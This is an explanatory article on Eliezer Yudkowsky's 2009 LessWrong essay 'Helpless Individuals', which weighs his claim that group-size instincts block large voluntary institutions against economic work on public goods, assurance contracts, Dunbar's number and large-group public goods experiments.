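# "Helpless Individuals": Eliezer Yudkowsky on why most large institutions never come to exist

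## What the essay argues

On 30 March 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, posted a short essay, *Helpless Individuals*, on the web forum LessWrong. He argues that people seldom organise on a large scale, even to get things that nearly all of them want, because they cooperate by instincts that evolved in groups of about 50 and fail in a population of millions. In his view, most of the large institutions that would serve everyone therefore never come into being. His main example is science, which gets its money from governments, companies and foundations and very little from individual donors.

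LessWrong was only weeks old when the essay appeared. It started in February 2009 according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, or in early March according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry. It was a community blog about human rationality where, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Less Wrong* page, users wrote posts and voted on them. Its first material came from Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky had written with the economist Robin Hanson since late 2006. The essay belongs to *The Craft and the Community*, a series of about thirty posts from March and April 2009. The series' index page describes it as "a list of action items and warnings" for people who might later build communities around rationality.

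Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute depended on donations, most of which came from a few rich people. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, lists three gifts for 2007 totaling $323,000: $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. *SIAI* describes the lack of a broad base of small donors as a surprise. Yudkowsky had therefore spent years trying to raise money for science from individuals when he remarked in the essay that he had learned at first hand how hard it is.

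Yudkowsky starts from the observation that people do give money away, to animal shelters for instance, and asks why they give it to so few kinds of thing. Economists explain this kind of trouble somewhat differently, using terms that don't appear in the essay. They would call funding basic research a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each person gains more by leaving it to the others. Research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Someone who sees its value may therefore still choose to be a free rider, who enjoys the benefits and lets others pay.

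### From bands of 50 to missing institutions

Yudkowsky assumes that human grouping instincts suit hunter-gatherer bands of 50 people who all know each other, and remarks that the survival of any large modern institution therefore starts to look miraculous. The essay offers no evidence for the number, but it links to *Dunbar's Function*, a December 2008 post in which he worked through some.

Dunbar's number is named after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared the size of primates' social groups with the relative volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Across 36 genera of primates, relative neocortex volume accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. From this relationship, Dunbar predicted a human group size of 148, with a confidence interval from 100 to 230. People rounded this to 150 and forgot the interval. Yudkowsky thinks a literal reading of the number is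 "more or less bogus". He puts a cohesive band at 30 to 50 people and treats 150 as the combined size of several related bands. Dunbar also estimated that 150 primates would have to spend 43% of their time grooming one another, which suggests that 150 is more a ceiling than a comfortable size. Yudkowsky also cites the online game World of Warcraft, where the player guilds with the tightest internal connections had about 50 members.

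In 2008, Yudkowsky drew mostly a point about control from this. A member of a band can talk to the chief and, if that fails, leave with a few friends to forage elsewhere. Employees of large companies and citizens of large countries often can do neither. Yet he observes that people still debate politics with an intensity that would make sense if they had a small tribe to persuade. The March essay keeps the premise but changes the question from whether individuals can influence the large institutions above them to whether they can get together and start new ones.

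Yudkowsky gives the figure as 50 in the essay and 40 in two other posts of the series. His argument only requires that the number be tiny compared with a nation's population.

Yudkowsky identifies several kinds of large institution that do exist. Governments have soldiers and police and can extract taxes, an arrangement he dates to settled farming and its surpluses. Corporations have a central management that controls the flow of money, which he ties to large-scale trade and the specialised professions. He explains religions by contagion. In big populations living close together, ideas spread and competed until some came with threats of damnation, promises of heaven and a class of professional priests. At the end of the essay he adds "occasional individuals of great power". He doesn't say what these have in common, but it seems to be that none of them needs a crowd of strangers to contribute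 for the common benefit, since people pay taxes because the police can make them and go to work because they are paid.

Yudkowsky argues that most other large institutions don't exist. He answers the question of how large institutions survive with "They don't!", and adds that the vast majority "simply fail to exist in the first place". The wording is awkward because he calls some of these institutions vital to the functioning of civilisation, yet civilisation functions without them. The sensible reading is that most of the large institutions that would leave nearly everyone better off, if people founded and paid for them, don't exist. Evidence for this is hard to find because nobody keeps a register of institutions that never started, and Yudkowsky names no missing institution outright (readers soon asked him for examples). The one case he works through is something that does exist.

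### Science as the case

Yudkowsky argues that science survives only because it doesn't rely on voluntary payments from the people who would benefit from it. He is answering an apparent counterexample, since science is large, old, and serves nearly everybody.

Yudkowsky admits to some irony in having learned this from other people's projects rather than his own fundraising. He had wondered why the devoted readers of the psychologist Seth Roberts didn't pool their money to test Roberts's hypothesis about obesity, and why no philanthropists were paying to test the polywell, a fusion device designed by the physicist Robert Bussard. He considered both projects ridiculously underfunded, given how many people would gain if the ideas turned out to be true. It then struck him that the difficulty was a general one, and that science is not a good "emotional fit" for people spending their own money.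 By emotional fit he means how well a cause rewards the feelings of the person paying.

Yudkowsky's example of a bad fit is research into the genetics of trypanotolerance in cattle, the ability of some animals to withstand the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. The work takes years and needs continual support, and even its last press release may not excite anybody. Supporters can't help out on Saturdays because the work requires specialists. Donors also don't get the quick feedback or sense of accomplishment that Yudkowsky thinks people need to keep spending. The project can show them a photograph of a scientist who earns the market salary or slightly less, whereas an animal shelter can show its donors the wide-eyed puppy they helped to a new home. The only kind of science he thinks might do better is research on a disease with gruesome victims, and he isn't confident even of that.

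This list is plausible, but it rests on one man's observation. It also concerns feelings rather than group size. An animal charity can have many donors who never meet, so the essay is missing a step between "our instincts suit 50 people" and "research is a bad emotional fit." The missing step is presumably that people in a band helped others they knew, close by and with quick results. A cause that can imitate those conditions will attract donations at almost any scale, but cattle genetics can't imitate them.

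Yudkowsky describes science funding as a two-stage process. First, somebody sets money aside for science as a whole. Legislatures and executives do this because they think a government ought to spend something on science, and he points out that the money isn't quite their own. Big companies allot some money to open-ended research. Large grassroots organisations may back science that suits their ideals, if they have enough of the self-reinforcing enthusiasm he calls an "affective death spiral". Private foundations spend what wealthy people have set aside for the sake of their reputations, and they favour science that sounds charitable, much as they might favour an orchestra. Scientists come in only at the second stage, when they compete for shares of this money before committees whose members seem like the right sort of people to judge them.

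A scientific project that asks society directly for resources is therefore rare. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions such as the moon landings and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but he credits these to politicians and the military rather than to any appeal scientists made to the public. In his harshest image, science has "fastened itself as a parasite" onto the few kinds of large organisation that can exist. He means that science depends on these organisations, and doesn't claim that it harms them. On his view, people's shared interest in science isn't what gets it done, and wouldn't be enough to keep it going if governments and companies lost interest. He doesn't recommend that the public take over, either. If people got into the habit of funding particular projects and nothing else about them changed, he expects that a lot of the money would go to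 "quantum gibberish".

Yudkowsky generalises from science to other causes. He says very few are a good emotional fit for people as they are, and he thinks this explains much of why so many individual interests have so little protection. His example is that 200 million adult Americans have tremendous trouble supervising the 535 members of Congress. That is about 370,000 adults for each member, so the trouble isn't a lack of people. His reasoning about science might carry over, since keeping an eye on a legislator is slow, mostly dull and seldom rewarding. But Yudkowsky gives the example only half a sentence and doesn't argue for it, so it shows how widely he thinks his point applies without being evidence for it.

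The essay offers no remedy, not even a suggestion that readers should give more. Despite the title, it doesn't describe what helplessness feels like; it calls individuals helpless because they can't get a large joint effort going. (The 2008 post comes closer to the feeling when it discusses rules from people one can never meet.) The essay also never mentions artificial intelligence, which is unusual for Yudkowsky but consistent with the site's rules. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, he had barred artificial general intelligence and the singularity (the idea of a runaway advance in machine intelligence) from the new site until the end of April 2009. The original text of *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, another post in the series, even leaves out his employer's name, calling it a nonprofit "that may not be named".

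### What the posts around it recommend

Yudkowsky gives his advice in the neighbouring posts, much of it for a narrower audience. *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* is about the crowd he moved in himself: programmers, atheists, libertarians and science-fiction fans. He had once sent a carefully written annual appeal for the institute to several mailing lists. Almost at once, people began posting their reasons for not donating. Some questioned the mission, and others suggested alternative funders but didn't offer to approach them. Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal, including one of $111.11 with a cheerful note. None of the donors wrote to the lists, so as far as they knew, each was alone, and the next day they could read a string of arguments against what they had just done. At the synagogue of Yudkowsky's childhood, by contrast, members called out their pledges from their seats,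 each pledge encouraged others, and people with objections raised them at some other time. His remedy is that people who agree should say so in public and be less embarrassed about caring strongly. The story is a little at odds with the essay, since some people gave gladly to a research institute that had no puppies to show them.

Yudkowsky also faults potential supporters in this crowd for holding out until a group changes to suit them. In *Your Price for Joining*, from 26 March, he compares this to the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Most people reject offers below 20%. In an Indonesian version with $100 at stake, players refused $30, about two weeks' wages. If 50 people each demand at least 20%, their demands add up to at least ten times what there is to share.

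He puts this down to instincts from groups of about 40, where half an hour's talk around the campfire might change the plan. Someone who deals with an organisation of 1,000 sees a single representative and misses the hundred other negotiations that have already taken place. The rule of thumb in *Your Price for Joining* is that if a project is worth supporting overall, and a flaw in it isn't worth fixing personally, then the flaw is no reason to stay out. He makes an exception for bad faith, and concedes that unconditional support would cause its own problems. He also admits that he may be prejudiced, because he spends his time trying to organise people who are hard to organise.

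*Church vs. Taskforce*, published two days later, accepts the limits of the instincts and proposes communities that work within them. Yudkowsky argues that churches give people a community almost by accident, while officially doing something else. He would like to see groups that aim to be communities and form around work that needs doing. Each would be roughly the size of a band, such as 50 Linux programmers in one city or, where there aren't enough of those, 15 people who work on open-source software of any kind. They would have to meet in person, since he didn't think the internet of 2009 was an adequate substitute. Such groups might give their members a good deal, but they don't solve the problem in *Helpless Individuals*, because a band of 50 can't fund a research programme or supervise a legislature, and he doesn't explain how large numbers of bands would act together.

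Yudkowsky comes closest to an answer in *Rationality*, the post just before the essay. He proposes that causes that are hard to appreciate without careful thinking should share the work of teaching people to think carefully. Each would lose some of its recruits to the others and gain some of theirs. He had reached this view after years of "bogging down" at the institute. He sees that the plan has its own free-rider problem, since a group could take recruits from the common pool and never mention the other causes. The shared teaching materials, he answers, could then drop any mention of that group. His other advice, which does concern emotional fit, is that causes should stop competing over which is the most important. An organisation he knew of had got nowhere by telling people "This is the best thing you can do", while the X Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors,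 had done very well with rich donors by offering them "a cool thing".

In *Money*, the post that follows the essay, Yudkowsky says that many people would sooner volunteer for a good cause than pay for it, and he thinks this wastes nearly everything that a modern economy is good at. A lawyer who serves soup for an hour could have worked that hour and paid someone else to serve it for five hours. People who don't grasp this intuitively treat money as optional in moral matters, and that alone, he suggests, may be enough to keep them from pursuing common interests in groups larger than 40. *Money* therefore attributes the failure to people not understanding what money does, while the essay attributes it to how emotionally unrewarding it is to give money to most causes. The two explanations are compatible, and he says in *Money* that he hopes to make a donation feel more like a good deed, but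 an argument can correct a misunderstanding more easily than it can make people feel moved by cattle genetics. According to the summary in *The Craft and the Community*, he suggests in a later post that people get the warm feeling from a small act of help in person, and then spend most of the money by cold calculation.

Only *Collective Apathy and the Internet*, from 14 April, deals with large numbers of strangers. It starts from the bystander effect, the finding that people in a group are less likely to step in than someone alone. The effect weakens when the bystanders know one another, as members of a band would. Yudkowsky notes that online bystanders are strangers in a group of unknown size, that they can't exchange glances, and that no one will single them out for blame. He lists some features a website might try: a video of the person asking for help, the names and photographs of those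 who helped first, a recorded thank-you for helpers to display, a count of how many others each helper brought in, and small cash bounties for tasks that someone can check. He doesn't claim that these would be enough, and he leaves the matter to his readers, including any founders of internet companies, as an "open, unsolved problem".

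## Readers' objections and the economics of cooperation

*Helpless Individuals* drew a lot of argument and moderate approval. In a 2025 copy of the forum's archive, it has 90 points from readers' votes and 244 comments, which is more comments than any of the 49 posts listed around it. *Money*, which Yudkowsky posted the next day, has 220 points and 132 comments. Readers can keep voting for years, so the scores are poor evidence of how the posts were received in their first week. The comment count also overstates interest in the essay's argument, since a long stretch of the thread is about whether living composers are as good as Beethoven. Of the readers who kept to the subject, some pointed to people who do give money or time to science. Others agreed that such giving is rare but disputed Yudkowsky's explanation.

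### Instinct or incentives

One reader remarked that standard economics already predicts that large public goods are hard to fund voluntarily. The same reader thought the appeal to evolution explained very little, since people would probably get better at funding modern science after a few hundred generations of it, as they would at anything else.

The prediction is much older than evolutionary psychology. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can easily find out what the other intends and sees that the plan fails if he backs out. He thought a thousand people could not, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Alex Tabarrok quotes the passage in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). Paul Samuelson gave the problem its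 modern form in 1954. He argued that each person does best by understating what a public good is worth to him, so no decentralised price system can determine how much of it to provide, as Tabarrok recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

Mancur Olson, an American economist, turned this into a theory of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member who contributes bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Suppose $10 of work produces $30 of benefit, split evenly among the group. The worker gets back $15 in a group of two, a gain of $5, but only 60 cents in a group of 50. Olson argued that large groups therefore act together only under coercion or with "selective incentives", rewards and penalties that depend on whether the individual has contributed. Trade unions,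 for instance, made membership a condition of getting a job.

Yudkowsky's list of surviving institutions fits this theory well, without any premise about hunter-gatherers. Governments and companies rely on coercion and pay, and heaven and hell are selective incentives for believers.

Instinct may still be part of the explanation, though not quite where Yudkowsky put it. In the example above, a group of 50 is already far too big for a selfish person to contribute, so we need to explain why bands cooperate more than why nations don't. Incentives are again part of the answer, because people who meet every day can reward and punish each other, but loyalty and shame probably help.

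Feelings also explain which causes get money. By Olson's reasoning, a shelter for other people's stray dogs should have at least as much trouble raising money as cattle genetics, yet people donate to the shelter. James Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, described a "warm glow", the private satisfaction people get from the act of giving. Yudkowsky's idea of emotional fit is roughly a theory of which causes produce that glow.

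Roko, writing on the forum in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), suggested that the private return on giving can even be negative. A large donor takes from a few people close by, such as a partner or children, who push back, and gives to billions who each gain a tiny amount and take no notice. Roko's evidence is thin: personal experience and some psychology research, including a finding that men spent more on conspicuous luxuries after romantic cues. One reader replied that families resent any drain on a person's time and money, charitable or not. That seems right, but the donor still faces the same penalty.

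### Naming the missing institutions

Readers had more trouble with the institutions that "fail to exist". One asked for examples. Another wrote a parody in which most people, including some extremely skilled in medicine, keep their bodies working by failing to exist. A more careful critic called the idea incoherent unless it means an institution that would exist if somebody could change one particular cause, and asked what that cause was in each case. The critic borrowed this approach from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who analyses causation by asking what would happen if someone directly set one factor.

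The rival explanations suggest different ways to create institutions such as a fund that ordinary people would support to test neglected fusion designs like Bussard's. If Yudkowsky is right about emotional fit, somebody would have to change the people or make the cause more moving. A reader proposed the second approach, comparing it to how conservationists use an attractive species to raise money for protecting a whole ecosystem. If the economists are right, it might be enough to change the terms on which people pay.

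It may also be that the fund shouldn't exist. The reader who brought up economics cited Ronald Coase, who treated the cost of organising people as a real cost, like that of equipment. If finding and persuading the backers would cost more than the fusion tests are worth, nobody loses by the fund's absence. But that cost can fall. Kickstarter, a website where many people jointly fund a project, opened in April 2009, a month after the essay, and Tabarrok wrote in Cato Unbound that crowdfunding had raised billions of dollars. So at least one useful institution that didn't exist when Yudkowsky wrote turned out to be possible.

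Yudkowsky's readers continued to use vague language. In *Open thread, Oct. 27* (2014), a participant complained that people used the phrase "civilizational incompetence" to end an inquiry without working out which specific failure they meant.

### Government as a form of cooperation

Yudkowsky's claim that science survives as a parasite, rather than because it serves a common interest, struck one reader as cynical. The reader asked why it couldn't be both, since governments presumably support science partly because the public is interested in it. Another said that one of the main purposes of government is to fund important work steadily over decades, and that nobody would want to rely on donations to maintain a bridge for 50 years.

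Economic theory supports these readers up to a point. A person who would never send money to a cattle geneticist may sensibly vote for a tax that makes everybody pay, because the tax prevents free riding. Publicly funded science could therefore be an example of the large-scale cooperation that Yudkowsky says hardly exists. He shows that the money passes through legislatures, but it would also do so if legislators were acting for the public.

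But supervising a legislature is a public good too. A voter who spends a week studying the science budget loses the whole week but shares any improvement with the entire country. Tabarrok adds that taxation creates "forced riders", people who have to pay for a public good they value at less than its cost, and that governments still need some way to discover what the good is worth. A government could therefore fund science for the public's sake and still spend too little or fund the wrong research. To show that science is only a parasite, Yudkowsky would have needed evidence that the spending doesn't follow public benefit, and the essay has none.

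### Who gives the first $10?

In the most useful comment, a reader raised the problem of thresholds. An animal shelter that is already running can help more puppies with another $10, but many research projects can't start with less than $100,000. That might mean $10 from each of 10,000 people, and the reader asked who would want to give first.

Suppose a $100,000 scientific project would benefit exactly 10,000 people, each of whom values the result at $15. If they all gave $10, each would be $5 better off. If the scientists can use money as it comes in, one person's $10 pays for one ten-thousandth of the work, which is worth 0.15 cents to the giver. If the project is useless below $100,000 and nobody refunds the gifts, the $10 benefits the giver only when all 9,999 others give too. A self-interested person would need to think this at least two-thirds likely. Even if each of the others were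 independently 99.9% certain to give, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 22,000.

The fear of wasting a gift is a different problem from free riding. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separated the two with the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to keep out a flood. A townsman who works on a dike that never reaches that height loses 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but someone who stays at home while the others finish it gains 950. Tabarrok imagines a town of people who would never knowingly free ride but who don't know this about one another. They may still let the town flood, since no one wants to waste effort on a dike that won't be finished. For Yudkowsky's argument, this means that people with excellent instincts could still fail to fund science.

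The reader who raised the threshold objection proposed a remedy called "Social Escrow", in which people pledge money on condition that enough others do so. The economist John Quiggin had welcomed PledgeBank, a website for such conditional pledges, nearly four years earlier. One pledge there asked people to give 1% of their income to charity if enough others would. Quiggin (2005), in *Pledgebank*, called the approach a way of overcoming free-rider problems, but it reliably overcomes only the fear that one's money will be wasted if too few others give.

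With 10,000 beneficiaries and a pledge that binds only if all of them sign, a signer loses nothing if the project falls short and gains $5 if it goes ahead. Nobody can free ride, because a single refusal cancels the project. But if people expect even one other person to refuse, they gain nothing by signing, and the small bother of filling in a form is enough to put them off. Everyone refusing is therefore as stable an outcome as everyone signing.

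Free riding comes back once the project can do without some of the people who would benefit. Suppose that 20,000 people value the result at $15 and the project still needs only 10,000 payments of $10. Each person faces these outcomes:

| How many of the other 19,999 pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 9,999 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 9,999 | $5 | $0 |
| 10,000 or more | $5 | $15 |

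Pledging is better only in the middle row. If each of the others has a 50% chance of pledging, the chance of the middle row is about 0.6% and the chance of the bottom row is 50%, so pledging leaves a person about $4.97 worse off on average than refusing. Any group of exactly 10,000 pledgers would be stable, because each would know that the project depended on them, but nothing determines which 10,000 people it should be.

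When forum members later reread Yudkowsky's old posts together, one wondered whether Kickstarter might help, and whether the problem was less about emotion than about coordination. Until recently, the reader noted, people had few convenient ways to put money into a large project and expect enough others to do the same. Kickstarter's success is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because many backers are in effect buying a game or a gadget in advance, and people who don't pay don't get one. Once a discovery in basic research is public, nobody can withhold it from people who didn't pay.

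Conditional pledges should work best where going first is the main danger. Cashman (2026), in *From Pluralistic Ignorance to Common Knowledge with Social Assurance Contracts*, applies them to opinions that many people in an organisation share but are afraid to voice. The donors Yudkowsky describes in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* were in a similar position, giving privately while the critics posted in public.

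### Paying people to pledge

Tabarrok invented the dominant assurance contract, which pays people who pledged if too few others do. In the earlier case, where all 10,000 beneficiaries must sign, the organiser could promise every signer a $1 bonus if anyone refuses. A person who signs then gains $1 if someone else refuses and $5 if everyone else signs. Signing is the better choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. In theory, everyone therefore signs and the organiser never pays a bonus.

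The forum post *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* recommends dominant assurance contracts for funding public goods, including AI safety, and complains that no one uses them. A reader replied that somebody would surely refuse to pay, perhaps because he worshipped the asteroid. One such refusal could cost the organiser $9,999. People have tried the contracts on a small scale. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contracts for Book Reviews and Blog Posts* (2023), the LessWrong user Arjun Panickssery offered to review a book by Steven Pinker if at least ten people sent him $20. If fewer did, he would send each payer $25, so he could lose at most $45.

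Lowering the threshold protects the organiser from a lone refuser but makes free riding possible again. Suppose there are 20,000 beneficiaries, 10,000 payments are needed, and each of the others has an even chance of signing. The bonus would have to be about $10, as large as the payment, to make signing worthwhile. The organiser would then have roughly an even chance of owing $100,000 in bonuses.

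All of this assumes that everyone values the result at $15 and that the organiser knows it. When people's values vary and only they know them, the contract raises far less. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* considers the case where values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. People then sign mainly because they might be decisive, and the chance of that shrinks as the group grows, from about 8% with 100 people to about 4% with 400. The money an organiser can expect to make therefore grows only with the square root of the number of people. (Tabarrok had written that it grows in proportion to the number, which appears to be a slip.) For 20,000 people with values spread evenly between $0 and $30, so that the average is still $15, the formula gives about $850 before research costs, although the research would be worth $300,000 to the group.

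A reader who had studied the same problem commented that there isn't much revenue once the group is much above 100, and that "you still need a benefactor". The figure comes from probability theory, not from the size of hunter-gatherer bands, but the conclusion about large groups is similarly gloomy. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. That is encouraging for small projects, but laboratory groups are far smaller than 20,000 people.

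### Inadequate Equilibria

Yudkowsky later moved closer to the economists' view. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions of their society. The title refers to what economists call a Nash equilibrium, a situation, such as everyone refusing to pledge, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone.

Yudkowsky starts from the stock market. It is hard to beat because anyone who notices an underpriced share can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up and corrects the mistake. Many institutions have nothing like this, so a mistake can last for years even after plenty of people notice it. He gives three kinds of reason why this happens. The people who decide may gain nothing by deciding well. Those who know the answer may have no credible way to tell those who need it. And a system may be stuck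 in a bad equilibrium that people could leave only by moving together.

His example of the first is the Bank of Japan, which he believes kept money too tight for years while its officials had no personal stake in the growth the country was losing. His example of the last is academic journals. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees look for it there, and the committees look there because the best work appears there. A better journal has trouble getting started for much the same reason that nobody wants to give the first $10. He also asks why American hospitals kept feeding some sick infants intravenously with a soybean-based fat that damaged their livers when doctors in Europe had a fish-oil alternative. He traces the failure through a chain of people who each had little to gain by fixing it.

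Conditional pledges are an obvious remedy to try for the third kind of failure. The discussion Ravid began in *Is there an assurance-contract website in work?* includes an offer to move to Phoenix if 75 people from the rationalist and neighbouring communities committed to going, and another to give $10,000 to cryonics research if 500 others did the same. Free riding is little threat to the first, since nobody can enjoy a community in Phoenix without going there. The second would raise about $5 million, but anyone who hopes to benefit from the research would rather let others pay for it. According to LessWrong's *assurance contracts*, forum members generally agree that the tools for making such pledges aren't good enough yet.

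In the 2017 book, Yudkowsky replaces much of his 2009 explanation. He names particular failures and says what would have to change, as the essay's critics had asked. Group size also matters much less in the book. The Bank of Japan's policy board has nine members, who can all talk to each other, and if Yudkowsky is right about them, they failed anyway. The essay presents governments as one of the few kinds of large organisation that manage to exist, but in the book an organisation can exist without doing its job.

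The book's later chapters return to emotion, but mostly to feelings about status, which Yudkowsky thinks make people reluctant to trust their own judgement over an institution's. Why a donor prefers puppies to cattle genetics is a separate question. Neither cause pays the donor back in money, so the preference has to come from how giving feels, which the 2009 essay still explains better than the book does.

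## Studies of group size and of who pays for science

*Helpless Individuals* depends on the factual claims that human cooperation suits groups of about 50 and that individuals don't pay for research. The first looks much weaker now than it did in 2009. The second is roughly right for ordinary donors, with one very large exception.

### Deriving a group size from brains

The prediction of 148 people in Dunbar's *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (1993) comes from this line, in which the neocortex ratio is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain:

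log(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log(neocortex ratio)

The human ratio is about 4.1, higher than any other primate's, so Dunbar had to extend the line past the animals he had fitted it to. The line is also steep, so a ratio 10% higher would have given a predicted group size of about 204.

Related species resemble one another partly because they share ancestors, so 71 species aren't 71 independent pieces of evidence. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the exercise with larger datasets and two kinds of statistical method that account for shared ancestry. The model they considered the best test predicted an average human group of 69, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 292. Their other main models gave averages from 16 to 109, and the widest interval ran from about 5 to 520. They concluded that nobody can derive a cognitive limit on human groups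 this way. All their intervals include Yudkowsky's figure of 50, but they are wide enough to include 10 and 100 as well.

Defenders of the number also point to people's personal networks. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* collects averages from Christmas card lists, phone records, wedding guest lists and Facebook, which range from 78 to 250 with an overall mean of about 154. These averages count the people someone keeps up with, but two donors to a research fund need never have heard of each other. In the blog post *The Dunbar Number as a Limit to Group Sizes*, someone who had run software companies and online forums guesses that creative and technical groups work best at 45 to 50 members. That may well be true of teams whose members have to talk to each other all week, but donors don't have to.

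### Bands and their neighbours

Field studies support the figure of 50 better than evidence from brains does. In *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) analysed who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies. The average person lived in a band of about 28 adults, most of them not genetically related. Including children would bring the total to near 50. Other estimates for whole bands are similar. *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* gives 20 to 40 people, and *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans* gives 35 to 80.

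So 50 is a fair figure for the number of people a forager camps with. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that cooperation breaks down at roughly that size, which is much harder to defend because foragers interact a lot with people outside their band.

Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, measured how much people interact across bands. They asked Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania about their dealings with randomly chosen adults of the same sex from across the population, covering 1,201 pairs. The northern Ache had numbered about 560, in some 20 bands, and the eastern Hadza about 950, in 49. The chance that two random adults did a particular activity together in a given year ranged from 5% to 29%, depending on the activity. Over about 11 years, around 90% of the Ache pairs had camped together, talked or shared meat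 at least once.

The Ache figures come from 32 people's memories of life some 40 years before they were interviewed. Sharing meat with a visitor is also very different from running an institution. The Ache had no leader over the whole people and never all gathered in one place.

Boyd and Richerson present the stronger evidence in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, because their cases involve hundreds of people producing something together. In 1771 the explorer Samuel Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou near the Coppermine River in northern Canada, using lines of markers to steer the herd. The Yurok of California built a weir across the Klamath River every year to catch salmon, with several hundred men cutting the timber and about 70 building the weir. In south-eastern Australia, 800 to 1,000 people gathered at the best places to trap eels. Hundreds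 also fought together, as in one Iñupiaq war party of 350 to 400 men in Alaska.

Some of these projects even had the threshold problem that a reader raised against the essay. People on the island of Mer, off Queensland, built stone fish traps even though a half-built trap lets the fish out at low tide. The traps averaged about 300 metres long, and one of that length would have taken roughly 4,300 trips with a load of stone.

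Boyd and Richerson acknowledge that they looked for cases where they expected to find them, so their collection can't show how common large-scale cooperation was. For the older hunts, archaeologists have to infer the number of hunters from bones and walls. One 8,500-year-old site in Colorado has the remains of about 200 bison, and the estimate of 150 participants comes from the quantity of meat. Recent foragers are also an imperfect guide to ancient ones. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* points out that many live on land that farmers didn't want and deal regularly with farming neighbours.

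However, even a few solid cases count against a limit near 50. They count much less against Yudkowsky's idea of emotional fit, because anyone could carry stones for a fish trap, see the wall getting longer, and eat the fish. By his criteria, these projects were excellent causes, and cattle genetics would still be a poor one.

Boyd and Richerson use their evidence to argue against what anthropologists call the mismatch hypothesis. It is close to Yudkowsky's premise, but usually serves to explain why modern people cooperate so much with strangers. Its supporters say that people have instincts for helping bandmates, and that these misfire in cities. Yudkowsky starts from the same bands to explain why people cooperate so little. If the premise can explain either outcome, some other factor must determine which one occurs.

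### Experiments with up to 1,000 players

Economists study the effect of group size with the public goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pool. Everyone then receives an equal return from the pool, including players who put nothing in:

payoff = (starting money − own contribution) + α × (total of all contributions)

Here α is what each player gets back for every unit that anyone contributes, and N is the number of players. When α is between 1/N and 1, the game is a collective action problem, because contributing makes the group richer but the contributor loses money.

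In a game with 100 players, 120 cents each and an α of 0.04, a player who contributes everything gives up 120 cents and gets 4.8 back. But if all 100 contribute everything, each finishes with 480 cents, four times what they'd have if nobody contributed.

Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams ran early large-group versions in 1994. In their most severe test, groups of 40 had an α of 0.03. One of these groups played for cash in a single session, and its contributions fell to about 5% of the players' money by the fifth round and to nothing by the tenth. This seems to support Olson, but it is the result of only one group. The other six played over several days for course credit, and their contributions followed the usual pattern, starting well above zero and declining.

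Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, did this on a far bigger scale. They linked laboratories at four German universities over the internet and recruited 5,160 people, mostly for groups of between 20 and 100. Each of their 14 set-ups had eight groups, which played ten rounds for cash. Five of the set-ups show the main results, with contributions as a share of the players' money:

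| Group size | α | First round | Last round | Average over ten rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

With α held constant, groups of 100 contributed slightly more than groups of 60. Halving α reduced contributions, and its effect was far larger than that of any change in group size. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute when the advantage of everyone contributing is obvious, which they measure by how far α exceeds 1/N. In the group of 60 with an α of 0.02, full cooperation would have raised each player's money by only a fifth, and those players contributed the least.

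They conclude that large groups can provide public goods much as small ones do. The comparison is fair, but the wording is a bit generous to both. By the last round, players in the groups of 100 were keeping more than 92% of their money, and players in the groups of eight were keeping 87%. The usual explanation is that many people will contribute if others do, but cut back when they notice that others are giving less than they are. Giving fell even in the groups of eight, which are far smaller than a band. Those players couldn't see who had given what, so they couldn't shame or reward particular people, as members of a real band can every day.

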